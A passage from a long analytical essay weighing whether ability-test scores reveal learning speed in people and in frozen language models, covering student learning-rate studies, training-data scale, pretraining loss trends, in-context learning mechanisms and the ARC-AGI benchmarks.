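Koedinger, Blaser and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, applied the method to general chemistry at American community colleges, with 183 students in one semester and 279 in the next. Students who are weak in mathematics tend to do badly in chemistry, and the researchers asked whether they also learn it more slowly. They estimated each student's mathematical preparation from how much the student's starting accuracy fell on topics that involved more mathematics. The correlation between this estimate and learning rate was close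 to zero in both semesters.

Students who already knew more chemistry learned faster, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.40. The practical effect was small. A typical less-prepared student needed about 17 opportunities to reach 80 percent and would have needed 16 at the better-prepared student's rate. But the correlations fit Robert Ebel's view that relevant knowledge is a large part of aptitude. The better-prepared students may also have been relearning material from an earlier course.

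Students differed more in how much they practiced. In the first semester, a student at the 75th percentile of mathematical preparation worked through about 1,570 practice opportunities, compared with 1,300 for a student at the 25th. Because the students who most needed practice did less of it, a test of mathematical preparation could have predicted who would learn the most chemistry without predicting who would gain the most from each exercise.

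### What students learn from the first lesson

The teacher and writer Justin Skycak raises two objections in *Critique of Paper*. One is that the learning rates are not very similar. He says students at the 75th percentile learn twice as fast per opportunity as students at the 25th in log-odds, and 1.5 times as fast in percentage points. The 1.5 ratio matches the published gains of 2.56 and 1.70 points. The twofold ratio is harder to reconcile with the paper. In log-odds, the typical slope is 0.09 and the typical gap between those percentiles is 0.018, so the two students would gain roughly 0.099 and 0.081, a ratio of about 1.2.

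The other objection matters more for premise 1. Students in these courses usually have a lecture or some reading before they practise, and the model's starting level is their accuracy after that. If one student understands the lesson at once and another barely follows it, the model treats this as a difference in initial knowledge.

Skycak illustrates this with the paper's own figures. Student A starts at 75 percent and reaches 80 percent after about 3.5 problems. Student B starts at 55 percent and needs 13. In log-odds, their learning rates are

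A: (1.39 − 1.10) / 3.5 ≈ 0.08

B: (1.39 − 0.20) / 13 ≈ 0.09

By this measure B learns slightly faster. If both knew nothing about the topic before the lesson, most people would say A learned faster. Chollet's formula would treat the lesson as experience, so A would get credit for extracting more from it if both began with the same priors. The growth model can't separate what students learned in the lesson from what they already knew, because its data begin after the lesson.

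Koedinger and colleagues suggest that the students who started high had met the material before, for instance by talking about fractions with a parent while making pancakes. They propose counting students' relevant experiences before a course to see whether these explain the initial differences. Until someone does, we can't tell from the data how much of the gap comes from earlier experience and how much from learning during the lesson.

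Skycak describes teaching a boy he calls M, who prepared for an American university-level calculus exam with an hour of conversation each weekend and about 400 problems, and got the top mark of 5. Five students in Skycak's accelerated school class did about 4,000 problems each and averaged 3.6. M had also spent three years discussing mathematics with Skycak every week, so he and the class didn't start with equal knowledge. Skycak calls M extremely unusual. A student this rare would hardly affect the averages in a large dataset, but students like him are overrepresented among mathematicians.

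### Which practice attempts enter the calculation

Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, questioned whether the spread in slopes is small. They obtained 26 of the 27 datasets, reproduced the original results closely, and then changed which answers they included.

Some students practised a skill far more than others. In one dataset, the typical student attempted a skill 5 times, but the longest record had 326 attempts. Only 16 percent of the records had more than ten attempts, yet they contained 80 percent of the answers and so had most of the influence on the result.

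When Lee and colleagues kept only each student's first ten attempts at each skill, the spread in starting level hardly changed, but the spread in learning rate increased in 18 of the 20 datasets they could analyse this way. The median increase was 118 percent. In all nine datasets with enough data to analyse short and long records separately, learning rates varied more in the short records, typically more than three times as much.

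One possible reason is that learning curves flatten while the model fits a straight line. Suppose one student masters a skill after 5 attempts and another after 15, and the software has both continue to 200. Neither improves for most of those attempts, so straight lines fitted to all 200 will have almost the same low slope, even though the first ten attempts would show a clear difference.

We can roughly estimate what this means for individual students. The typical standard deviation of learning rates was 0.025 before the change, and a 118 percent increase raises it to about 0.055. The average slope in the shortened records was about 0.126. If learning rates follow a bell curve, students at the 25th and 75th percentiles would gain about 0.09 and 0.16 per attempt, a ratio of 1.8. Starting from 65 percent, the slower student would need about eight attempts to reach 80 percent, and the faster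 student about five. At the average slope, a student with a low start would need about nine attempts, and one with a high start about two. Starting level would still matter more, but learning rate would no longer be negligible. These estimates combine medians from slightly different sets of data, so they are only approximate.

Lee and colleagues do not claim that their shorter records reveal true learning rates. Early attempts alone provide less data per student, and software often moves students on as soon as they master a skill, so short records may come disproportionately from fast learners. They conclude that the question is still open. Simpson and colleagues used the same model on the same kind of data, so their replication probably has the same weakness, despite its size.

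### Learning per hour

People may also differ in how much they learn in an hour even if they gain equally from each exercise. In *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages*, Prat, Madhyastha and colleagues (2020) taught Python to adults who had never programmed. Participants worked through an online course in ten 45-minute sessions and had to score at least 50 percent on each lesson's quiz before going on. For the 36 people in the analysis, the researchers measured learning rate as the number of lessons completed per session.

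The fastest learner completed 2 lessons per session and the slowest 0.81, a ratio of about 2.5. They weren't trading accuracy for speed. People who moved through the course faster also wrote better programs at the end, with a correlation of 0.79. Tests the participants had taken before the course predicted their learning rate quite well:

| Test before the course | Correlation with learning rate |
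| --- | --- |
| Fluid reasoning | 0.66 |
| Aptitude for foreign languages | 0.56 |
| Numeracy | 0.52 |
| Updating of working memory | 0.45 |

This is close to what premise 1 requires, since scores on a reasoning test predicted how fast people with no experience of the subject would learn it. But the study had only 36 people, so the true correlation for fluid reasoning could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. The course was also short, at less than eight hours.

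The 2.5-to-1 ratio compares the fastest and slowest learners in the group, while the ratios from Koedinger's data compare the 25th and 75th percentiles. The typical difference in the Python course was smaller. The average rate was 1.25 lessons, with a standard deviation of 0.24, which puts those percentiles at about 1.09 and 1.41, a ratio of 1.3.

Lessons per session also depend on things the growth model leaves out, such as how quickly people read, how much they understand from an explanation, and how many exercises they get through. Suppose two students both gain 0.1 log-odds from each exercise, but one does 20 exercises an hour and the other 10. Koedinger's method would give them the same learning rate, while Prat's would rank the first well ahead. Koedinger and colleagues prefer to count exercises because calendar time doesn't measure how much practice someone had. For a research career,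 time may be the better measure. A doctoral student has a few years to learn a field, and one who learns twice as much per hour will know more at the end, whatever the reason.

### Learning without noticing

For some kinds of learning, researchers have looked for stable differences between people and found none. Han, Thompson and Reber (2025) studied implicit learning, which happens without a person's awareness, in *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning*. Participants watched circles move down a screen and pressed a key as each one reached its target. Nobody told them that the circles followed a repeating sequence of 12. With practice, people became more accurate on this sequence than on others, and the difference in accuracy measured how much they had learned.

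In the first experiment, 60 people learned four different sequences. If some people were better implicit learners, they should have done well on all four. But the correlation between people's rankings on different sequences averaged only 0.05, while the correlation for their general speed at the game averaged 0.91. In the largest experiment, 165 people learned up to twelve sequences each, and none of the tests of reasoning, working memory or processing speed predicted how much they learned.

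The measure of learning is a difference between two accuracies, so it can be noisy, like a gain score. If it were mostly noise, the rankings would be unstable even if some people really were better learners. Han and colleagues found moderate agreement when they tested people twice on the *same* sequence, so the measure is not all noise, but the noise could easily hide small differences between people.

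This kind of learning resembles mirror-tracing, which H.M. could still improve at without remembering his practice. It probably contributes to a surgeon's or a laboratory technician's dexterity. Reading a proof or making sense of a failed experiment requires conscious learning. The results from the Cambridge students and the Python beginners suggest that people do differ in conscious learning, and that ability tests partly track the difference.

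### Tests that include some teaching

To find out how well someone learns, researchers can teach that person something during the test. This method, called *dynamic testing*, developed partly from the work of the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky in the 1930s. In a typical version, a child tries some puzzles alone, gets a short lesson on how to solve them, and then tries similar puzzles. In another version, the examiner gives increasingly specific hints and counts how many the child needs. Two children who each solve 4 puzzles out of 20 at first may solve 6 and 15 after the lesson, a difference that a conventional test would miss.

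Dynamic testing is meant to reduce the advantage of children who have already had good teaching. But gain scores, which measure the improvement between the two tests, are unreliable, especially when the lesson lasts only minutes. Examiners can instead use the second score or the number of hints the child needed, though both also reflect what the child knew at the start.

*The Predictive Validity of Dynamic Assessment* (Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs, 2008) reviewed 24 studies of how well dynamic tests predict achievement. The tests predicted best when every student received the same help, regardless of their answers, and for students with disabilities. The result for students with disabilities makes sense if conventional tests are most misleading for children whose past schooling suited them badly. The review doesn't establish a general advantage over conventional tests for typical students or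 for future researchers.

Denis Dumas and Daniel McNeish have developed an alternative, *dynamic measurement modelling*, which needs no special lesson. They take scores from tests that children sat over several years, fit a curve for each child, and estimate the level at which it will flatten. They call this ceiling the child's *learning capacity*. One suitable curve is

score = start + (ceiling − start) · *t* / (*m* + *t*),

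where *t* is time in years and *m* is how long a child takes to get halfway from start to ceiling. Suppose child A has a start of 20 and a ceiling of 100, child B has a start of 50 and a ceiling of 90, and *m* is two years for both. After six years, both score 80. A test in that year would rank them equally, but A's curve is still rising faster and will end up 10 points higher.

In 2017, Dumas and McNeish applied the method to mathematics scores from a national study of American children. They found that estimated capacity depended less on family background than a score from a single test did. In a later study with Kevin Grimm, they used verbal scores from people whom researchers had followed for decades, and found that capacity estimated from early tests predicted later verbal scores better than conventional scoring did. This is the most direct evidence that measuring growth can improve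 a forecast. However, the method needs several tests per person, and estimated capacity depends heavily on the shape of curve the researchers choose, especially when most of the learning is still to come. A later verbal score is also a much narrower outcome than success in research.

### If learning rates barely differ

If Koedinger's original estimate is right and people differ little in how much they gain from each exercise, an entrance test would predict later success mostly because it measures what applicants already know, how well they reason, or how much they are likely to practise. The first two are accumulated skill, which a benchmark also measures in a frozen model. Similar gains from each exercise would also fit the military data, in which high scorers stayed ahead by about the same amount year after year.

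A person could still have better prospects than a model with the same score. If nearly everyone learns at a similar rate, we can expect a student at 55 percent to reach 80 percent after about 13 more exercises, and we have no such general rule for models. But we expect this because we know the student is human, and adding a similar amount of learning to everyone's score would hardly change how people rank. The score itself would not predict differences in learning, contrary to premise 1.

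Even small differences in learning rate can matter over a long career. With the same amount of practice, a student who needs 6.9 exercises to master a skill will master about 14 percent more skills than one who needs 7.9. If the ratio is closer to 1.8, as the shortened records suggest, the faster student will master 80 percent more. The advantage could grow if each new skill makes the next one easier to learn.

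Researchers also rarely get exercises with hints and immediate feedback. They learn from papers, conversations and failed experiments, which is more like the first lesson that Koedinger's method leaves out. This kind of learning probably varies more between people, and the Python study suggests that reasoning tests predict it. Premise 1 is therefore more plausible for learning from explanations, and for learning per hour, than for improvement per exercise. But the Python learners had less than eight hours of lessons, and nobody has yet shown that the same tests predict how fast scientists learn over the years of training that premise 1 describes.

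## Does a frozen model's score show only what it was taught?

A score indicates learning speed only when the test-takers have had roughly similar chances to learn, and a person and a language model have not had similar chances. This is a large part of the case for premise 2, that a frozen model's score shows the skill it acquired in training, not how efficiently it learns.

### How much text people and models learn from

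Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, so a 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million. Most leading developers don't say how much text they use, but Alibaba trained its 2025 model Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, or between 300,000 and a million times as many as a 13-year-old has heard.

Anthropic's models are probably on a similar scale. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, so a model that uses 200 billion weights per token could have processed at most about 83 trillion tokens. Anthropic hasn't published the number of weights, so this is only a rough guide.

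These ratios don't translate directly into learning efficiency. A child learns from seeing, touching and trying things, which a word count doesn't include. Most of a model's training text is irrelevant to any given test, and Chollet's formula counts only relevant information. Learning curves also flatten, so a model may have acquired most of its skill from a small share of its data, just as the student with 10,000 hours of programming practice may have been very good after 100.

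Researchers can learn more about this question by training models on much less text. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, allows entrants at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category. Much of the text is speech, including speech to children. The organisers test the models on grammar and comprehension. In the first year, the winning entry beat models that had trained on trillions of words. But it had trained on the same text hundreds of times, and under Chollet's formula each pass adds experience if the model learns something it had missed before. In 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes. The tests are also far easier than olympiad mathematics, so although the result shows that a child's supply of words is enough for learning grammar, it doesn't show that the same supply is enough for research.

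Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how well a model could perform if developers had a fixed amount of text but unlimited computing power. They used 200 million tokens and combined several techniques, including larger models, repeated passes over the text and pooling the predictions of separately trained models. Their standard method would have needed about five times as much text to do equally well. Part of the gap between people and models therefore exists because developers have had little reason to use text sparingly, though a fivefold reduction closes very little of a 300,000-fold gap.

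### Achievement or intelligence?

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) looked for an equivalent of general mental ability in 591 language models. They compared the models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and larger models generally did better, though with diminishing returns. Ilić and Gignac left open whether this general factor reflects intelligence or achievement.

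A general factor would appear even if the models differed only in how much training they had received. If a hundred children learned equally fast but had attended school for anything from one to twelve years, those with more schooling would do better at arithmetic, spelling and geography. A psychologist who ignored their ages would therefore find a strong general factor, but it would measure years of schooling. Psychologists avoid this mistake by comparing children of the same age, but language models differ enormously in size and training data. To separate fast learning from long training, researchers would have to compare models that had learned from the same data.

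In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a *novel* goal through perception and thought, and artificial intelligence as a system's maximal capacity to achieve one through computation. They classify success at tasks a system has trained for as achievement or expertise rather than intelligence. They concluded that the evidence at the time pointed more to artificial achievement and expertise than to artificial intelligence.

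Whether a goal is novel depends on who is pursuing it. The same olympiad problem may be new to a 13-year-old and familiar to a model that has read thousands like it, so it could measure intelligence in one and achievement in the other. This difference is a good reason not to equate their scores. But Gignac and Szodorai's definitions don't limit how much preparation a system may have. A model that could solve novel problems only after reading most of the internet would count as intelligent by their definition, though Chollet would call it an inefficient learner.

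Test designers can also mix knowledge with other abilities by accident. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, a 2025 forum post, argues that METR's short tasks (such as a web search) require little specialised knowledge, while its long tasks (such as machine-learning programming) require a great deal. A model with a longer time horizon may therefore be better at sustained work or just know more about machine learning.

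### Problems that were not in the training data

A model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that didn't exist when it was trained. Claude Opus 5's training data ended in May 2026, two months before the olympiad in which it got full marks. Unsolved problems are a better test, because there is no known answer to leak into the data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's models began solving unsolved problems in mathematics once their pretraining reached a certain level.

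A frozen model's score can show more than what its developers taught it, just as a pupil who solves a new kind of problem has gone beyond the lesson. Gignac and Szodorai's 2024 conclusion needs updating for the same reason, since finding a proof that no mathematician had found is a novel goal. But generalizing is not the same as learning efficiently. In Chollet's formula, a harder generalization raises the numerator and the priors and experience behind it raise the denominator, so a correct answer to a new problem is evidence about the numerator only.

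For ordinary benchmarks, it is hard to prove that a problem was absent from the training data. Developers can search the data for exact copies of the questions, but the search will miss translations, paraphrases and discussions of the solution. Some of the data was generated by other models, which may have been trained on a question and reproduced it in different words. Outsiders usually can't search the data at all. There are signs of test material in training data even for the ARC puzzles, which Chollet designed to resist memorisation. Problems thought to be unsolved may also have published solutions. In October 2025, GPT-5 seemed to have solved several such problems, but it had found the solutions in older papers.

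A problem can also be only partly absent from a model's training data. An olympiad problem can be new even though the trick that solves it has appeared in fifty earlier problems. Similarly, the student who had never added the multiples of 3 remembered a formula for adding whole numbers. OpenAI has tried to avoid leaks by testing its models on its own unpublished code. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion of that model by its developers, quotes one of them calling this code the best such test they have. But OpenAI's programmers presumably use the same languages and many of the same libraries as everyone else, so their code would still resemble published code.

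### Ending the training data at a chosen date

Researchers have more control if they choose a model's training data from the start, for example by using only text written before a certain date. Researchers in Zurich and Cologne have built Ranke-4B, a family of small models each trained on about 80 billion tokens of historical text. The earliest model's training text ends in 1913, so the model should have no information about the First World War. If such a model correctly describes a later discovery, either it worked the discovery out or later text got into its training data.

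Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a very demanding version of this test. Developers would train a model only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Most of the necessary knowledge already existed. Physicists had special relativity and a description of space and time as a four-dimensional whole, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. The model would have to connect these ideas and findings, then find the equations.

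If the model succeeded, memory could not explain the result, provided that no later text had leaked into its training data. But the test would be much weaker evidence of efficiency. Suppose the model had been trained on as much text as Ranke-4B, about 60 billion words. Someone who reads for four hours a day at 250 words a minute gets through about 440 million words in 20 years. The model would still have had more than a hundred times as much text as Einstein is likely to have read.

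A failure would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than exists today, so the model might be weak at everything, including mathematics. Einstein spent years on the problem, took several wrong turns, and needed his friend Marcel Grossmann's help to learn the necessary geometry. A model that had to answer in one conversation would also have no chance to do that kind of learning, which is what premise 4 is about.

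Later knowledge can leak in here too. A scanned book from 1905 may have a modern introduction, and a library may have misdated another. Post-training is riskier still, because the example answers come from people or models already exposed to later physics. Testers can also leak it through their questions. Asking what acceleration and gravity have in common, for example, gives away one of Einstein's main insights.

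Withholding a single subject is less dramatic than the 1911 test, but it shows more about learning efficiency. The 1911 test shows only whether a model succeeds, while withholding chess data and then restoring it measures how much practice a model needs, which we can compare across models.

### Which thing is the learner?

Whether a score is evidence about learning also depends on what we count as the learner. One candidate is the weights, which don't change during a test. They are therefore like the booklet the chess coach wrote, which Chollet would call a skill program. If the weights are the learner, premise 2 is true but trivial, since no test could measure the learning efficiency of something that doesn't learn.

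Another candidate is the deployed agent, meaning the weights, the context window and the harness. Everything stored in the weights then counts as priors, and the text the agent encounters while working counts as experience. Most benchmarks present each problem in an empty context window and give no feedback, so the agent has very little to learn from. Premise 2 is true of these benchmarks because of their design. It would be less true of a long task in which the agent had to try things, see what failed and change its approach, because the score would partly reflect how quickly the agent adapted.

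We could also treat the developer's whole training process as the learner, including the algorithms and the people who choose the data. The trillions of training tokens are then its experience, and the benchmark tests what it learned from them. The score reflects learning in this case, but we can judge how efficient that learning was only if we also know how much data the process used.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much the choice matters. Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, the trained weights contain 900 of those bits, and a few worked examples in the context window supply 50 more. The agent then has priors of 0.9 and experience of 0.05. The examples by themselves reveal little of the solution, so we set the generalization difficulty at 0.9. The training process started with almost nothing, for priors of 0.01, but it went over relevant material many times,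 for experience of 2. Its practice was much more like the test, so its generalization difficulty is 0.2. The core of Chollet's formula gives

Agent: 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05) ≈ 0.95

Training process: 0.2 / (0.01 + 2) ≈ 0.10.

The model gives the same answers in both cases, but the agent looks nearly ten times as efficient as the process that produced it.

This problem hardly arises with people, because the person who takes the test also did the learning, and will still be learning years later as a researcher. A model's score comes mainly from its training process, which ends before the model starts work. If that process was efficient, we can expect the developer's next model to perform well, but that doesn't mean this one will learn quickly in a laboratory.

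For the argument about research, the deployed agent is the learner that matters, because it would do the research. Premise 2 therefore holds for benchmarks of short, separate problems, whether or not the problems are new to the model, but it is weaker for long tasks that reward adaptation.

### Pretraining loss as a learning curve

Developers do measure how well the training process is learning. *Pretraining loss* is low when a model gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

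loss = −(1/*N*) · Σ ln *p*(token | all earlier tokens).

*Perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from this kind of prediction, and that other methods mainly harness it. He released the loss of OpenAI's models on unpublished code that the company keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability models gave the correct token rose from 37 to 47 percent.

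In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

This looks like a learning curve that has suddenly become steeper, but the horizontal axis shows release dates, not practice. A learning curve for the training process would plot loss against the amount of data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated such a curve in 2022. If *M* is the number of weights in a model and *D* the number of training tokens, then

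loss = *E* + *A* / *M*^0.34 + *B* / *D*^0.28.

*E* is a floor that no amount of training can get below, because some of the text is unpredictable. *A* and *B* are constants that depend on the training method. The last term is the part of the loss caused by limited data, and halving it takes about 12 times as many tokens. A developer that trains on more data moves along this curve. Only a better method improves skill-acquisition efficiency, because it gives a new curve with a lower loss for the same data.

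OpenAI's graph can't separate the two, because it doesn't show how much data or computing power each model used. The acceleration does suggest better methods, since each further drop along a fixed curve takes more data or computing power than the last. Making the loss fall seven times as fast would require a very sharp increase in one or the other. McCandlish's figure also suggests that Anthropic, at least, has improved its models without an enormous increase in computing power. But nobody can calculate a gain in data efficiency from these figures unless the companies also publish their token counts.

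Some of the curve's shape may come from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the concern that the company changed its *tokenizer*, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a passage has a total loss of 225. The loss per token is 0.90 if the old tokenizer divides the passage into 250 tokens, but 0.98 if the new one produces only 230. The newer model would look worse even though it predicted the passage equally well. Mowshowitz also reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the acceleration is a measurement artifact.

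Pachocki acknowledges that the unknown floor also makes the numbers harder to interpret. The same drop in loss could reflect very different amounts of learning. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68, which would take about six months at the recent rate, would eliminate half of the remaining avoidable loss if the floor is 0.60, but only about a sixth if it is 0.30.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection, for our purposes, is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal index of overall capability:

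| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but their scores differ by more than 15 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

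Kaplan also objects that developers can shift the loss by changing the training mix or the test format. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. Each company also tests its models on its own code, so we can compare how fast their losses are falling but not the losses themselves.

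Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much models improve for reasons that loss doesn't capture. He took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the loss of their pretrained versions on text newer than any of their training data. He then fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best such models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. The result was similar for code and ordinary web text, which makes it less likely that testing on code distorts OpenAI's curve.

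Ivanov isn't sure that the estimate carries over to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, about half of the recent rise in benchmark scores came from something other than better prediction of text. Some of that half came from further training with reinforcement learning. But models can also score higher by reasoning for longer before they answer, which requires no new learning.

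## Learning within a task: in-context learning and the ARC-AGI tests

A deployed model's weights stay fixed, so anything it learns from its own work must come from the text in its context window. According to premise 3, it learns little. That could mean it hardly improves during a task, or it improves but loses the improvement when the task ends. The ARC-AGI tests bear mainly on the first claim. On the newest test, the best models' scores rose from below 1 percent to 100 percent during 2026.

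### How a frozen model uses examples

Suppose someone gives a language model a made-up word and two examples: blick 3 is 7, and blick 5 is 11. The model then has to complete "blick 10 is". The first example fits both "add four" and "double it and add one", but the second fits only the doubling rule, so the answer should be 21.

The model converts each token into a long list of numbers, then passes these lists through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* compares every token with the earlier ones and mixes in information from those that match best. After enough layers, the list for the last token depends on both examples, and the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token. If the process works, 21 gets the highest probability. The examples change only the temporary numbers that the model computes from the text. If we delete the examples and ask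 for blick 10 again, the model can only guess.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, made in-context learning well known. Until then, developers usually adapted a language model to a new task by adjusting its weights on thousands of examples. GPT-3 could often do the task after reading a few examples in its input. Its accuracy on three-digit addition was 34 percent with no examples, 66 percent with one, and 80 percent with more. OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the addition problems and found only 17, so GPT-3 can't have memorised most of the answers. But the examples didn't teach it addition from scratch, since it got a third of the problems right without them. The researchers left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples or recognised tasks it had met in training.

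### What happens inside the layers

The simplest account of in-context learning is copying. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied *induction heads*, parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier appearance of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. If a story has introduced Captain Okafor, the next "Captain" makes "Okafor" more likely. Induction heads form abruptly during training, just as the model becomes much better at using its context. Disabling them in small models greatly weakened in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was mostly that the two changes happened at the same time. Exact copying can't explain the blick example, because 21 doesn't appear in the text.

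Another possibility is that the layers carry out a small learning algorithm. Suppose the examples follow the rule *y* = *w* · *x*, where *w* is unknown, and the examples are *x* = 1, *y* = 3 and *x* = 2, *y* = 6. *Gradient descent*, the standard method for training neural networks, starts from a guess such as *w* = 0 and changes it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. With a step size of 0.2, which happens to be ideal here, the first step gives

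*w* = 0.2 · (3 · 1 + 6 · 2) = 3,

so the prediction for *x* = 4 is 12. We can reach the same prediction without ever writing down *w*:

0.2 · [3 · (1 · 4) + 6 · (2 · 4)] = 12.

This version weights each example's answer by how well its input matches the new input, and a simplified attention layer can do the same calculation. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found that small models trained on such problems behaved almost exactly as if they took these steps. Large language models use more complicated attention and learn from ordinary text, so the result may not apply to them.

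Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, describe the process as working out which familiar task the text belongs to. If *r* stands for a rule the model already knows, then

P(answer | examples) = Σ_r P(answer | *r*) · P(*r* | examples).

After the first blick example, "add four" and "double it and add one" might each have a probability of one half. The model would then predict 14 and 21 with equal probability for blick 10. The second example reduces the probability of "add four" to zero. Both accounts could be true, since a model could use a learning algorithm for some tasks and recognition for others.

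### Learning or retrieval?

If recognition explains most of the improvement, in-context learning is largely the retrieval of skills learned in training. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found evidence for this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They gave models examples with random answers, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative" regardless of what the reviewer thought. Someone learning the task from these examples would learn nothing useful, but the models did only slightly worse than with correct answers. They apparently used the examples to identify the kind of task and the form of the answer.

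Larger models don't always behave this way. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues consistently swapped the labels, so that good reviews were labeled "negative". Small models mostly ignored the swap, but large ones followed it, even though it contradicted what the words meant in their training data.

In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) argues that in-context learning satisfies a mathematical definition of learning but generalizes poorly. As the number of examples grew, the choice of model and the wording of the prompt mattered less. But accuracy differed widely between tasks with a similar formal structure, and the models were sensitive to differences between the examples and the test problems. De Wynter concludes that the models pick up regularities in the prompt and that this isn't a robust way to learn.

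The dispute is partly about how much the model learns from the examples. Choosing one rule from 1,000 equally likely ones takes about 10 bits of information, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A model that identifies the blick rule has therefore gained a little from experience, and its priors supplied the rest. A harder test would use rules that the model has never stored, or that combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways.

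### Puzzles with a new rule each time

Chollet published such a test, ARC-AGI-1, alongside his definition of intelligence in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, such as filling each enclosed area with yellow. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answers to old puzzles doesn't help.

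According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5 percent in 2024. OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, then reached 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation. In the 2024 competition, other developers briefly trained their models during the test and scored up to 53.5 percent. This training changes the weights, so those scores are weak evidence about a frozen model.

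ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grid format of the earlier test but requires more steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 on the earlier test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best competition entry that year scored 24 percent and cost 20 cents per puzzle. The next year's winning entry scored 91.25 percent, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

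Before that rise, *ARC Prize 2025* described the performance of reasoning models as still constrained by "knowledge coverage". The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that these models can automate a field if their training covers it well and a computer can check the answers. It contrasts them with people, whose reasoning is supposedly not bound by knowledge of the field. That contrast is too sharp, given the research Anastasi cited on how much chess and physics experts depend on a large store of knowledge.

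The foundation also suspected that models had been trained on puzzles like its own. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the grids as numbers and never mentioned ARC-AGI or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC-AGI does. A developer could also have a model invent puzzles, check its solutions by computer, and train on millions of the successful attempts. A new puzzle would then resemble many in the training data, and the score would again mostly measure accumulated skill.

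### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and in later levels the player has to combine what they have learned.

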